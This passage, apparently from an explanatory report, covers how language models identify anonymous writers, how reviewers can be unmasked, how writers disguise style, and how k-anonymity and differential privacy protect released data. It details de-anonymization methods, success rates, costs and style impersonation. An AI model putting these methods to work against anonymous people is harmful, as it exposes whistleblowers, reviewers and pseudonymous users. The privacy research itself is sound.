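To measure exposure more directly, Desai and colleagues gave the models only a name or username and asked them to rate how well they knew that person, from 0 to 3. Fable identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and 76% of those by people it rated 3. For Reddit accounts, Opus's ratings predicted its success better than posting activity did. Given one account that Opus identified and one that it missed, the identified account had the higher rating about 89% of the time and the higher posting activity 78% of the time.

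Fable's success at naming an author seems to depend more on how much text by or about that person it was probably trained on than on fame in the ordinary sense. Among ICML reviewers, its success correlated only weakly with a person's number of papers (0.13) or citations (0.11). It correlated more strongly (0.31) with how often the person's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of web text.

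The number of people AI can recognize is also growing. Fable came out less than two months after Opus and named nearly twice as many Reddit users. More reasoning per query also helps. For accounts Fable rated as only a little familiar, it correctly attributed 8% of comments at its lowest reasoning setting and 38% at its highest, though the size of this gain is uncertain because it comes from just 19 accounts. More reasoning barely helped with accounts it rated very familiar, and raised its success on unfamiliar ones only from zero to 8%.

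Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. Among the six researchers who contributed their private reviews, it named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews and 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write. Only two people had written those summaries, so length may not fully explain the gap.

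### Can the searcher tell which names are right?

Fable is right about a third of the time, and its confidence levels make it much more useful by helping to show which answers are correct. On the public texts, it stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. That is about 22% recall at 87% precision, the measures used for other identification systems. It gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers.

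Other models' stated confidence is much less reliable. Gemini 4 Argon was right 53% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. DeepSeek was right 7% of the time at the same threshold, so someone who trusted it would usually accuse the wrong person.

Even Fable's precision depends on whose writing it sees. It gave a wrong name with at least 25% confidence for about 3% of all the public texts. On a forum where it knew almost none of the users, it might confidently name only 2% of them correctly. If it made confident mistakes at the same rate there, only 37% of its confident answers would be right. The searcher would need a stricter confidence threshold, just as police need a lower false-match rate when they look for fewer people in a crowd.

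Another way to check a model's guess is to ask it the same question again. Desai and colleagues ran Fable five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers (77%) were right. Most of its wrong guesses changed from one run to the next.

A list of candidates helps even more. ICML publishes a list of its reviewers, except those who opt out, so an author angry about a rejected paper could get it. When the researchers gave Fable the 3,672 names on the 2020 list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Only 84% of the reviews were by someone on the list, so Fable named the right person for about nine in ten of those.

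GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents in a related test with a nearly identical prompt. If ICML reviews cost about the same to process, each correct name would cost about 12 cents, including the cost of failed attempts. Lermen and colleagues' agent costs at least ten times as much per name, but it can find people whose writing no model has learned to recognize.

### Topic, style or memory

A model might name a paper's author just by knowing who works on that subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers that a detector had labeled as human-written. From five keywords about each paper, Opus named two likely researchers, and one of them was an author for 12% of the papers. The figure was 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text. Knowledge of the field therefore accounts for much of the success with papers. The gain from the full text may not come from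 style, because the text still included citations, and researchers often cite themselves.

Reviews are different because the reviewer doesn't choose the subject. Opus named the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when given the review. Self-citation explains a little of this success. Of 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable named the reviewer in 80% of those and 17% of the rest.

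The remaining clues are a mixture of expertise and habit that is hard to separate. For one signed review in *Nature Sustainability*, Fable cited the reviewer's description of themselves as mainly a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of the link between income and happiness, and British spelling with a slightly foreign sentence structure. Only the combination of these clues narrowed many candidates to one. Across 5,000 ICML reviews, Fable was right more often when its explanation mentioned prior work or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned the layout of the review. This is suggestive at best, because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. But using AI to reword a text and mask its style lowered accuracy without eliminating it, which also suggests that both content and style matter.

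Memory of the texts can't explain the results, because the ICML reviews were never public and every public text appeared after Opus came out. The models have learned something about the writers that carries over from a person's published papers to a review they wrote in confidence. For the person hiding, the effect resembles a face gallery, except that nobody has to build it for the purpose. AI companies produce it as a by-product of training on text from the web.

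The methods in the two studies therefore put different people at risk. Lermen and colleagues' method could identify a retired engineer who has published nothing under her own name but mentions her town, her old employer and her hobby in a forum. A model that knows a columnist's work could recognize her in an anonymous essay, even if it contains no personal facts. Most whistleblowers are probably not recognizable from one text, but their employers have a small pool of suspects and years of their emails to compare. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, tested a method suited to that case. It splits the candidate texts into small groups, has a language model pick the one in each group most likely to share an author with the unsigned text, and repeats this with the winners. It beat earlier methods on blog posts and on emails from the energy company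 Enron.

### Unmasking peer reviewers

Academic journals and conferences usually hide reviewers' names from authors so that reviewers can be frank without fear of revenge. Under double-blind review, they also hide authors' names from reviewers to prevent favoritism. Reviewer anonymity failed at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, when a software flaw exposed the identities of people connected with more than 10,000 submissions. Reports of harassment, intimidation and attempted bribery of reviewers followed, according to Wang and Luo (2026) in *ECHO*.

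Wang and Luo asked whether an author could unmask a reviewer without any such flaw, using only documents that conferences already publish. Large conferences often require authors to review other people's submissions, so a reviewer's own paper is probably among that year's submissions. Finding that paper would narrow the candidates to its few co-authors.

To have a way of checking the answers, they took reviews from F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their names, and removed the names and other direct clues. Their program, ECHO, compares each review with the abstract of every candidate paper and with the authors' published reply to their own reviewers. Some comparisons concern content, such as shared technical terms. Others concern style, and for these the program first replaces citations, numbers and technical words with placeholders, leaving the small words, hedges and punctuation.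 It then rescales each similarity score x to show how far it stands out from those of the other candidates:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for that kind of score. A weighted sum of the z scores gives each candidate a total, U, and the estimated probability that candidate i is the reviewer's own paper is

P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(Uⱼ)

with the sum running over all candidates. Finally, a language model reads the 20 leading candidates and reorders them.

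A typical review had 414 candidate papers from the same broad field. ECHO ranked the right paper first for 34.6% of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4%, compared with 0.5% and 5.3% for random guessing. With a stronger language model in the last step, the right paper came first 56.4% of the time. The test covered only 298 reviews, and the right paper was always among the candidates, which an author at a real conference couldn't count on. ECHO also identified papers rather than people, but an author who combined its results with the public list of reviewers might need little more to identify a reviewer.

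Anonymous papers could often be traced to their authors before language models. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study that identified authors 40–45% of the time from a paper's citations alone, and later work that reached 73% using the text and references. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested whether language models from 2024 could identify authors with less information. They gave the models only a title and abstract and a choice of five researchers, usually from the same field. The best model ranked the correct researcher first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers.

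Chance is a fairer baseline than the human volunteers, who did worse than the 20% expected from guessing randomly among five names. Their result suggests either bad luck in a small sample or a flaw in the test. The model did about twice as well as chance, but it had more trouble when the other candidates worked on very similar problems. Unlike Desai and colleagues, Gloire and Mitra found almost no difference in accuracy between senior and junior authors, possibly because the model chose from five names and didn't have to recall an obscure one.

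Authors' anonymity in peer review may always have depended mainly on reviewers choosing not to find out who they are. A reader commenting on Weinberg's *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (2026) observes that philosophers can often tell whose paper they are reviewing from its topic and style, or could find the draft online, so blind review already relies partly on honor. Reviewers have less reason to trust that others will leave them anonymous, because the person with the strongest motive to identify them is an author whose paper they have just criticized. Weinberg doubts that academics will be willing to depend on such authors' restraint, and wonders whether journals will turn to AI reviewers, which have no identity to protect.

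## Can writers hide from AI models that know their work?

A reviewer who fears an angry author, or an employee publishing a letter about abuses at work, can try to avoid being identified by changing their writing style. Researchers call this adversarial stylometry. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) tested it on 45 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person supplied about 6,500 words of their formal writing and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In the first, they described their neighborhood while hiding their style however they liked. In the second, they described their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*.

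The participants had no training in stylometry and spent about an hour on the whole task. Yet when they hid their style, three programs of the day did little better than guessing, though they had reached over 95% accuracy at best. The programs attributed the McCarthy imitations to McCarthy up to 67% of the time, depending on the program. Machine translation into another language and back did little to hide the writer.

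Software that counts common words and punctuation is easy to upset. Brennan and colleagues cite earlier work on the Federalist Papers, in which 14 changes per thousand words were enough to make a program credit Hamilton with Madison's essays. (Those researchers altered the word counts, not the sentences.)

The 2012 study had no control group, and this made the disguises look better than they were. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated it with 65 new writers. Everyone wrote the same essay about their neighborhood, and a random third or so received no instruction to hide their style. These are the shares of essays that the main program matched to the right person among ten candidates:

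| Method | Right author named |
|---|---|
| No disguise | 36.6% |
| Translated into German, then Japanese, then English | 28.9% |
| Translated into German and back | 26.5% |
| Translated into Japanese and back | 23.6% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 21.5% |
| Hiding one's style freely | 14.0% |
| Guessing | 10.0% |

The program did badly even on the undisguised essays because people were writing about a new subject. In the original study, the ordinary samples were easier to match because, unlike the disguised passages, they often shared a subject with the writer's other work. Part of the effect that Brennan and colleagues attributed to disguise therefore came from the change of subject. Disguise still helped writers avoid identification, though the groups were small and nobody retrained the software on disguised writing.

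Translation has practical problems too. One writer's misspelling, "optomistic", survived translation through German, and a habitual misspelling can identify the writer. Wang and colleagues also warn whistleblowers against pasting drafts into online translators, because a government or large employer may be monitoring internet traffic.

### Getting a model to edit out the clues

Language models can do the rewriting much better than the translators of 2012. They can also look for revealing facts, which remain after a change of style. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote that they had walked past to see the "left shark" live after their final exams. The comment names no place, so a commercial tool that deletes names and addresses would leave it unchanged. But the left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime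 show in Glendale, Arizona, so a reader who knows this can guess where the writer lived.

Their method sets one model to guess and another to edit. If tᵢ is the text after i rounds of editing, each round runs

Aᵢ = M_inf(tᵢ)

tᵢ₊₁ = M_anon(tᵢ, Aᵢ)

An inference model reads the text and lists the traits it can infer about the author, such as age, sex or location, with its reasons. An anonymizing model then removes or blurs the passages behind each inference. The two steps repeat until the inference model can no longer infer anything or the process hits a fixed limit on rounds. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the author's sex and the second removed subtler phrasing, after which the inference model could no longer infer it.

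On real Reddit comments, three rounds of editing cut the share of correct guesses from 66.3% to 45.3%. The edited texts were also more useful than those from Microsoft's commercial anonymizer, and a panel of 50 people preferred them. Small models running on the writer's own computer also beat the commercial tools, so writers can anonymize a draft without sending it to a company.

If a guesser still gets 45% of the answers right, the text still reveals a lot about the writer, although some of those answers would be right by luck. The loop also removes only the clues that its own guesser can detect. A writer who cleans a post with a 2024 model may leave clues that a 2026 model can use, and the post will still be online. Staab and colleagues left writing style out, partly because they considered guesses from style alone unreliable.

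Other tools concentrate on style. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) chains three methods on the writer's own machine: a language model imitates someone else, translation software takes the text through several languages, and another program paraphrases it line by line. Imitation may be less useful against programs that check whether two texts share an author. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that prompted imitations did not fool them. But a program that rejects an imitation hasn't necessarily identified who wrote it, so a failed impersonation may still hide the writer.

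### What paraphrasing does against current models

These tools were mostly built for an opponent that compares texts. The newest models can name some writers from a single text with nothing to compare it to, and Desai and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing stops them. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style harder to identify while keeping the content. It rewrote every text twice, and then Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon itself tried to name the author. The figures after rewriting are averages of the two versions:

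| Texts | Opus, original | Opus, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six researchers | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Signed journal reviews (about 700) | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers on language and computing | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

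Rewriting removed 62% of Opus's correct attributions on the private reviews, 38% on Reddit and only 10% on the papers. The 62% figure rests on very few people. By Desai and colleagues' numbers, about 115 of the 164 private reviews that Opus attributed correctly came from the two most senior of the six researchers. So the result mostly shows that Argon could hide those two, and it is weaker evidence about peer reviewers in general. Rewriting was not tested on the much larger set of reviews from the 2020 machine-learning conference.

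Rewriting gave little protection to writers the model knew well. Opus rated the author as very familiar for 34 stories. It named the author for 32 of these stories before they were rewritten and for 27 or 28 afterwards.

No one tested Claude Fable 5.2, the best model at this task, on the rewritten texts. It identified the writers of 31% of the original Reddit comments. If rewriting reduced its success rate by the same proportion as it did Opus's, Fable would still identify the writers of about 19% of the rewritten comments, more than Opus identified from the originals. On that assumption, a single new model release would more than cancel the benefit of paraphrasing.

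The test also favored the writers because both models got the same prompt as before, with no hint that anyone had disguised the text. Someone trying to identify a writer who expected paraphrasing could tell the model to ignore style, or train a model on rewritten text. Earlier researchers who trained attribution software on disguised writing recovered some of its lost accuracy. Even when they guessed the wrong disguise tool, the software did no worse than without that training.

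### What a paraphrase keeps

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, which includes much of what identifies a writer, such as what they know, what they have read, the objections they raise, and the examples they think of. A paraphrase of the *Nature Sustainability* review that Fable attributed would lose the British spelling but keep the specialist's view of income and happiness, which was the reason for writing the review.

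This may explain the order of the results. Opus could often name a paper's author from the title and abstract alone, so rewording the paper removes little of the evidence. A review's subject reveals much less about its writer, so the model depends more on habits of phrasing and organization. Stories fit this explanation less well, since fiction depends so heavily on style. Perhaps plot and theme also identify novelists, or perhaps the famous authors who account for most of the correct answers are hard to disguise.

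Writers can also remove the content. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) proposes generating synthetic text to protect authors. This might suit someone sharing a collection of texts for research, but it wouldn't help a whistleblower, whose letter has to report what really happened.

Another result seems to show that AI can hide a writer almost completely. Among the 1,559 signed journal reviews, a detector labeled 770 as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer of only 1% to 4% of those. Fable's figures were:

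| Detector's label | Reviews | Reviewer named |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 571 | 45.4% |
| Mixed | 218 | 23.8% |
| AI | 770 | 3.5% |

The three rows contain different people, so the differences between them may not be caused by the use of AI. Reviewers who let AI write for them may be less well known than those who don't, and there is no original version of their reviews to compare with. In many cases the AI may have supplied the opinions as well as the wording, leaving little in the text that could identify the reviewer. The prompt also asked for a human author, and some replies gave no name and said that an AI had written the review. These count as failures to identify the person, even if the replies were correct. The paraphrase test avoids most of these problems because it compares each text with its own rewritten version, and it found a much smaller effect.

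A rewritten text may also be recognizable as rewritten. On test documents in which a person had the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose, Fable labeled the prose as AI-written 81% of the time. A forum that bans AI writing might remove a rewritten post, and a newspaper might doubt a tip that reads as if a chatbot wrote it. In a company where few people use AI to write, a rewritten text could draw attention to those who do.

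### Writing as somebody else

The knowledge that lets a model recognize a writer also lets it impersonate one. Desai and colleagues gave Opus only the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums where they posted, and asked for two comments in each person's style. They then asked Opus who had written the comments. Among the 166 accounts that Opus said it knew and had also identified from real comments, it named the imitated person for at least one of the two comments in 74 cases (45%). It never did so for the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor had identified.

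Someone who hides behind a real person's style can get that person accused. The amateurs' imitations didn't put McCarthy's job at risk, but imitating a colleague could get the colleague fired. Because a text could be a forgery, anyone a model names as its author has an honest defense. That defense is probably stronger in court than with an employer or an online mob, who may not wait for proof. The imitations written by a model fooled that same model, but nobody tested them on other models or on people who knew the target.

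### If everyone writes alike

Many people now use AI to polish their writing without trying to hide who they are. If this makes their writing more alike, each of them might become harder to identify. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 880,000 texts, found that writing became more uniform after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with the complexity of Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts varying less from text to text.

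To test the cause, they had three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) rewrite 2,000 texts written before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50% in most cases, but it rose for the abstracts when Llama 3 was asked only to correct grammar. The meaning barely changed, and 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original, where 1 is identical.

How much shelter this gives depends on how many bits it removes from the evidence. If writers' scores on some measure follow a bell curve, and software can still measure each writer as precisely as before, the loss is

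bits lost = ½ × log₂(old variance ÷ new variance)

Halving the variance of one writing habit removes half a bit of identifying information, which has the same effect as increasing the number of possible authors by 41%. If rewriting did the same to ten independent habits, the loss would be five bits, equivalent to 32 times as many possible authors. That loss would matter much less against a model that relies on content, which the rewriting left almost unchanged, than against a program that only counts words.

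Sourati and colleagues didn't try to name authors, but they did test whether software could guess authors' traits. They scored it with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |

Rewriting the texts removed nearly all the clues to age, but the software kept about 60% of its advantage over guessing for gender and party. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, notes that the link between social words and gender survived rewriting, while the link between words about the future and age weakened. The rewritten texts also looked more often like the work of older, male and Democratic-leaning writers, so a careless profiler would misjudge many people in the same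 direction.

A careful profiler could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by training on rewritten texts. Sourati and colleagues trained their software on the original texts and then applied it to the rewritten ones, like a voice attacker who hasn't noticed the disguise. AI rewriting may also expose people who don't use it. If most of a forum's members polish their posts with the same few models, someone who keeps their own odd punctuation may stand out more than before.

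### What platforms and AI companies could do

A writer controls only part of the evidence that could identify them, because the rest is years of old posts on other people's servers. Withholding those posts would defeat the purpose of a forum, so Lermen and colleagues instead call for platforms to rethink their policies on pseudonymous users.

Limits on bulk access would help most against methods that search many accounts. To search about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, a pipeline must collect and summarize all their posts, and a cap on downloads makes that slow and conspicuous. A cap does much less against someone investigating a single account, who needs only pages that any visitor can open. It does nothing against a model that has already learned a user's writing, although it might keep later posts out of the next model. How well a model recognizes users seems to depend on which posts AI companies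 collect. Desai and colleagues suggest that Fable recognizes so many members of programming forums because companies may favor such forums when training models to write code.

The companies could also have their models refuse to name authors, but the models rarely do. When Desai and colleagues used the API, the connection through which programmers reach a model, Fable and Opus refused more often than the others, but still for fewer than 2% of documents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Fable gave no answer for about a quarter of Reddit comments (323 of 1,258), compared with 14 through the API. The same model can therefore refuse far more often than it does through the API. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing them.

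Refusing more often would block some ordinary questions, such as who wrote a poem or an old letter, because a model often can't tell whether the author wanted to stay unnamed. In a closer look at 1,000 texts, Fable's refusals most often cited the harm of naming the wrong person. Its refusals to name Reddit users rarely mentioned privacy. If a model declines only to avoid errors, it has less reason to decline as it becomes more accurate, and accurate answers are the ones that threaten anonymity.

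Refusals also work only while a company controls the model. The one downloadable model in the test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rarely named the right author, so the models that can reliably identify writers are currently the ones whose makers can restrict them. If downloadable models reach Fable's accuracy, their makers won't be able to remove the ability from copies people have already downloaded. Removing usernames from training data might prevent a model from learning to name Reddit users, but neither group of researchers tested this.

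Deleting old posts doesn't remove what an existing model learned from them. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. The finished model consists of those weights and contains no list of the texts, so when a post disappears from the web, the company has no entry to delete. Whatever the model learned about the writer is spread across weights that it also uses for everything else.

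Fable's training data runs to June 2026, so it may still recognize someone who deleted their entire Reddit history that July. Deletion does prevent an agent from finding the posts on the live web, unless somebody has archived them. It may also make future models less likely to recognize the writer, if companies train them on fresh copies of the web and don't reuse the old ones.

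## Can data about people be released without exposing them?

A hospital, census office or search company has more control over what its data reveals than a forum user has over what can later be inferred from a post, because it holds its records privately and can decide what to compute from them before outsiders see anything. Removing names isn't enough, since a few ordinary facts single out most people. The two best-known alternatives are k-anonymity, which makes each record share its identifying details with several others, and differential privacy, which adds randomness to what the institution publishes.

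### Hiding in a group of k

Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in 1998. In this method, the publisher lists the facts that an outsider might already know about someone, such as ZIP code, age and sex, which researchers call quasi-identifiers, and blurs them until every record shares its values with at least k − 1 others. A common choice for k is five. *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (Carey, Dick and colleagues, 2023) proves that an outsider with no other information has at most a 1/k chance of picking someone's record correctly.

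This limit covers only the choice of record. If all five people in a group have the same illness, an outsider learns the illness without having to choose. The publisher also has to guess which facts outsiders know, and Netflix did not expect anyone to use film ratings. A cautious publisher can avoid the guesswork by treating every column as a quasi-identifier, but Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, shows how to attack even that version. This example has six people and k = 3:

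| Real record | Published record |
|---|---|
| 91010, $125,000, Covid: yes | 9101x, $75,000–150,000, hidden |
| 91011, $105,000, Covid: no | 9101x, $75,000–150,000, hidden |
| 91012, $80,000, Covid: no | 9101x, $75,000–150,000, hidden |
| 20037, $50,000, Covid: no | 20037, $0–75,000, hidden |
| 20037, $20,000, Covid: no | 20037, $0–75,000, hidden |
| 20037, $25,000, Covid: yes | 20037, $0–75,000, hidden |

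Blurring makes data less useful, so a sensible program blurs no more than it must. An outsider who knows this can infer some of what was hidden. If the last three people had all given the same answer about Covid, the program could have published it and still had three identical rows. It hid the answer, so the group must contain at least one yes and one no. By the same reasoning, the first three people don't all live in one ZIP code. With k = 2, a hidden yes-or-no column in a group of two must contain one yes and one no.

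Cohen proves that, for some kinds of data, an outsider can use such clues to recover a large part of what the publisher hid, without any other information. The recovered values don't identify anyone by themselves, but they restore detail that makes it easier to match records to people. Cohen had not tried the attack on real anonymization software, and knew of no free package that guarantees the minimal blurring the attack relies on.

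Cohen also attacked a real dataset, the student records that Harvard and MIT had published from their online learning platform, EdX. Experts had made the records 5-anonymous to comply with US student privacy law. Cohen identified three of the students through LinkedIn and found that thousands more were potentially vulnerable. Even three identifications are a counterexample to the claim by the method's defenders that nobody had broken a dataset that experts prepared under strict rules.

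K-anonymity can also fail when someone appears in two releases. Suppose two hospitals each publish 5-anonymous records, and the same woman has been a patient at both. An outsider who knows her age and ZIP code finds five possible diagnoses in each release. If only one diagnosis appears in both lists, it is probably hers, even though each hospital followed the rule.

Outside information is also getting cheaper to collect. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., December 2026) describes an AI agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query. It answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. It can also use details that a data publisher would be unlikely to list as quasi-identifiers. In one case, it worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which abbreviated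 the street name and house number.

### A limit on the computation itself

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, doesn't require a guess about what outsiders know. Let M be a computation that involves chance, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one person's data changed. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

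P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, any result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were different. A smaller epsilon (ε) sets a stricter limit on how much that likelihood can change. At zero, the data have no influence on the result, so it is perfectly private but useless.

Randomized response, a survey method from the 1960s, shows how this works. A researcher asks people whether they have ever shoplifted. Each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A shoplifter says yes with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾, and someone who has never shoplifted says yes with probability ¼. Either answer is three times as likely from one group as from the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

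If the researcher thought there was a 10% chance that someone had shoplifted, a yes raises it to 25%, and anyone who said yes can blame the coin. The researcher can still estimate the total. If a share p of people have shoplifted, the expected share of yes answers is

y = ¼ + p ÷ 2

so p = 2y − ½. If 30% of people say yes, about 10% have shoplifted.

### Ten answers from one person

If the researcher asks the same person ten times, and the person flips new coins each time, the ratios multiply. Ten yeses are then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely from a shoplifter as from anyone else, and epsilon grows to ten times ln 3, or about 11. After ten yeses, the researcher who began 10% sure would be more than 99.9% sure.

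A shoplifter will typically say yes seven or eight times out of ten, so ten yeses in a row is the extreme case. But even eight yeses and two noes give a ratio of 729, which raises the researcher's estimate from 10% to about 99%.

Researchers call this composition. The epsilons add up, even across different questions, so ten statistics about the same people, each with an epsilon of 1.1, have a combined epsilon of at most 11. A publisher can therefore set a total in advance, called a privacy budget, and divide it among everything it plans to release. The person in the survey can protect themselves more simply by flipping the coins once and giving the same answer every time.

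K-anonymity offers no such arithmetic. The two hospitals had no way to work out how much their releases would reveal together.

### Why later attackers gain nothing

Cloaked photos, disguised voices and paraphrased posts protect people against the software that their makers tested, but better software may defeat these protections. The inequality limits how much the published result can depend on one person's data without assuming anything about the attacker, so no future program, computer or outside database can use the result to learn more about that person than the limit allows. For example, if the coin made a shoplifter say no in 2026, the researcher's file still won't contain the true answer in 2050.

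Moving first therefore doesn't put the publisher at a disadvantage, as it does almost everyone else who tries to stay unnamed. The publisher can't take the figures back, but the party trying to identify people gains nothing by waiting. Another release about the same people can weaken the protection, however, because it uses up more of the privacy budget.

The limit does not cover the original records. A census office has people's true answers, unlike a researcher using randomized response, so a thief could still steal them or a court could order their release. The limit also does not prevent inferences about groups. If a study shows that smokers often get cancer, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not that smoker took part.

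### What the protection costs

Randomized response makes estimates less accurate, especially for small groups. If 10% of 10,000 respondents have shoplifted, a direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Randomized response has a standard error of 0.9 points, so it would need about nine times as many respondents to be as accurate. With 50 respondents, its standard error is 13 points, which is larger than the 10% being estimated.

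An office that people trust with their true answers can publish a much more accurate count by adding noise once, to the total, than by adding it to each answer. At an epsilon of 1.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 people. That is negligible for a city, but it is over 6% of the population of a street with 20 residents, and it can reduce a count of two or three people from a minority to zero.

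The mathematics doesn't tell anyone which epsilon to choose. This table shows what the limit allows an outsider to conclude if they started out 1% sure of some fact about a person:

| Epsilon | Highest ratio (e^ε) | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1.1 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Carey and colleagues prove that if each of n people sends one report with a given epsilon, an attacker can name the sender of a random report with probability at most e^ε ÷ n. Among a million people, that limit is about three in a million at an epsilon of 1.1 and about 2% at an epsilon of 10. Among 10,000 people, the limit at an epsilon of 10 is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The true risk may still be low, but showing that would take another method.

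### The 2020 US census

The choice of epsilon became a public dispute when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 count. Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a respondent. In 2010, census block, age and sex were enough to single out 44% of the population, according to a figure Cohen cites. At the time, the Bureau protected respondents mainly by swapping some households between areas.

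US Census Bureau staff later attacked the Bureau's own 2010 tables. They worked backwards from the published totals to a list of individual records, 46% of which were exactly right on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They then combined the list with commercial databases and correctly named 52 million people, or 17% of the population. For 2020 the Bureau therefore added noise to nearly every population count below the state level. State totals stayed exact, so the noise didn't affect how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives.

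The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau had no control group. A block with many residents will probably contain someone of any common age and sex, so a random guess is often right. They calculated that most of the Bureau's matches could be expected by chance. Local planners and redistricting experts complained about the results, which included blocks with children but no adults. Alabama sued in 2021, but a three-judge federal panel refused to stop the Bureau, largely because the state couldn't show harm from figures the Bureau hadn't yet released.

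The Bureau instead weakened its formal privacy guarantee to make the data more accurate. It raised the total epsilon from as low as 4.5 in its test files to 19.61 in the final redistricting data. At that level the ratio e^ε is about 330 million, so the formal limit on what an outsider could learn rules out almost nothing. That limit is a worst case, though. The Bureau spread the total epsilon over many tables and levels of geography, so the noise in any one block's figures hides more than the total suggests.

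The census also contains larger errors than the noise added to protect privacy. The Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 count missed about 5% of Hispanic residents and 3.3% of Black residents. Most people never see those errors, while a block listed as having children and no adults is obviously implausible.

The dispute has since become partisan. In September 2025, Republican youth groups in Florida sued the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau. They argued that the noise violates the constitutional requirement of an actual count, and asked the court to keep it out of the 2030 census as well. The Bureau has already published the 2020 figures with the noise in them, and it can't make those figures more private, whatever happens to the method.

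### Sharing Google's searches

Search queries are harder to anonymize than census answers because they are free text that doesn't fit into tables, and the rare ones are both the most revealing and hard to obscure. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and journalists soon identified one user from her searches.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act now requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share search data with rival search engines in anonymized form. In July 2026 the European Commission set out how. Google must:

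- remove account, device and network identifiers and the time of day
- drop any query containing a name or other recognized item that 50 or fewer signed-in users searched for in the previous 13 months, and drop unusually long queries
- report location only by region, and only where at least 1,000 signed-in users that day shared the same region, language and type of device
- break each person's history into fragments of at most three related queries.

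The Commission chose not to require k-anonymity across the text and the other details together, because that would have made the data less useful. Instead, the companies that receive the data must keep it separate from their other data, submit to audits and promise not to identify anyone.

Google appealed in September, objecting that it would have to share searches "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It also warned of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*). The first deliveries could come in early 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*).

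In October and November 2026, a team of six intruders tried to break the anonymization. They had six months of searches from six countries. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) report that Alphabet paid for the test, supplied the data and checked the answers, but had no part in designing the attacks. The senior researcher was Khaled El Emam, whose method had underestimated the risk in the location data.

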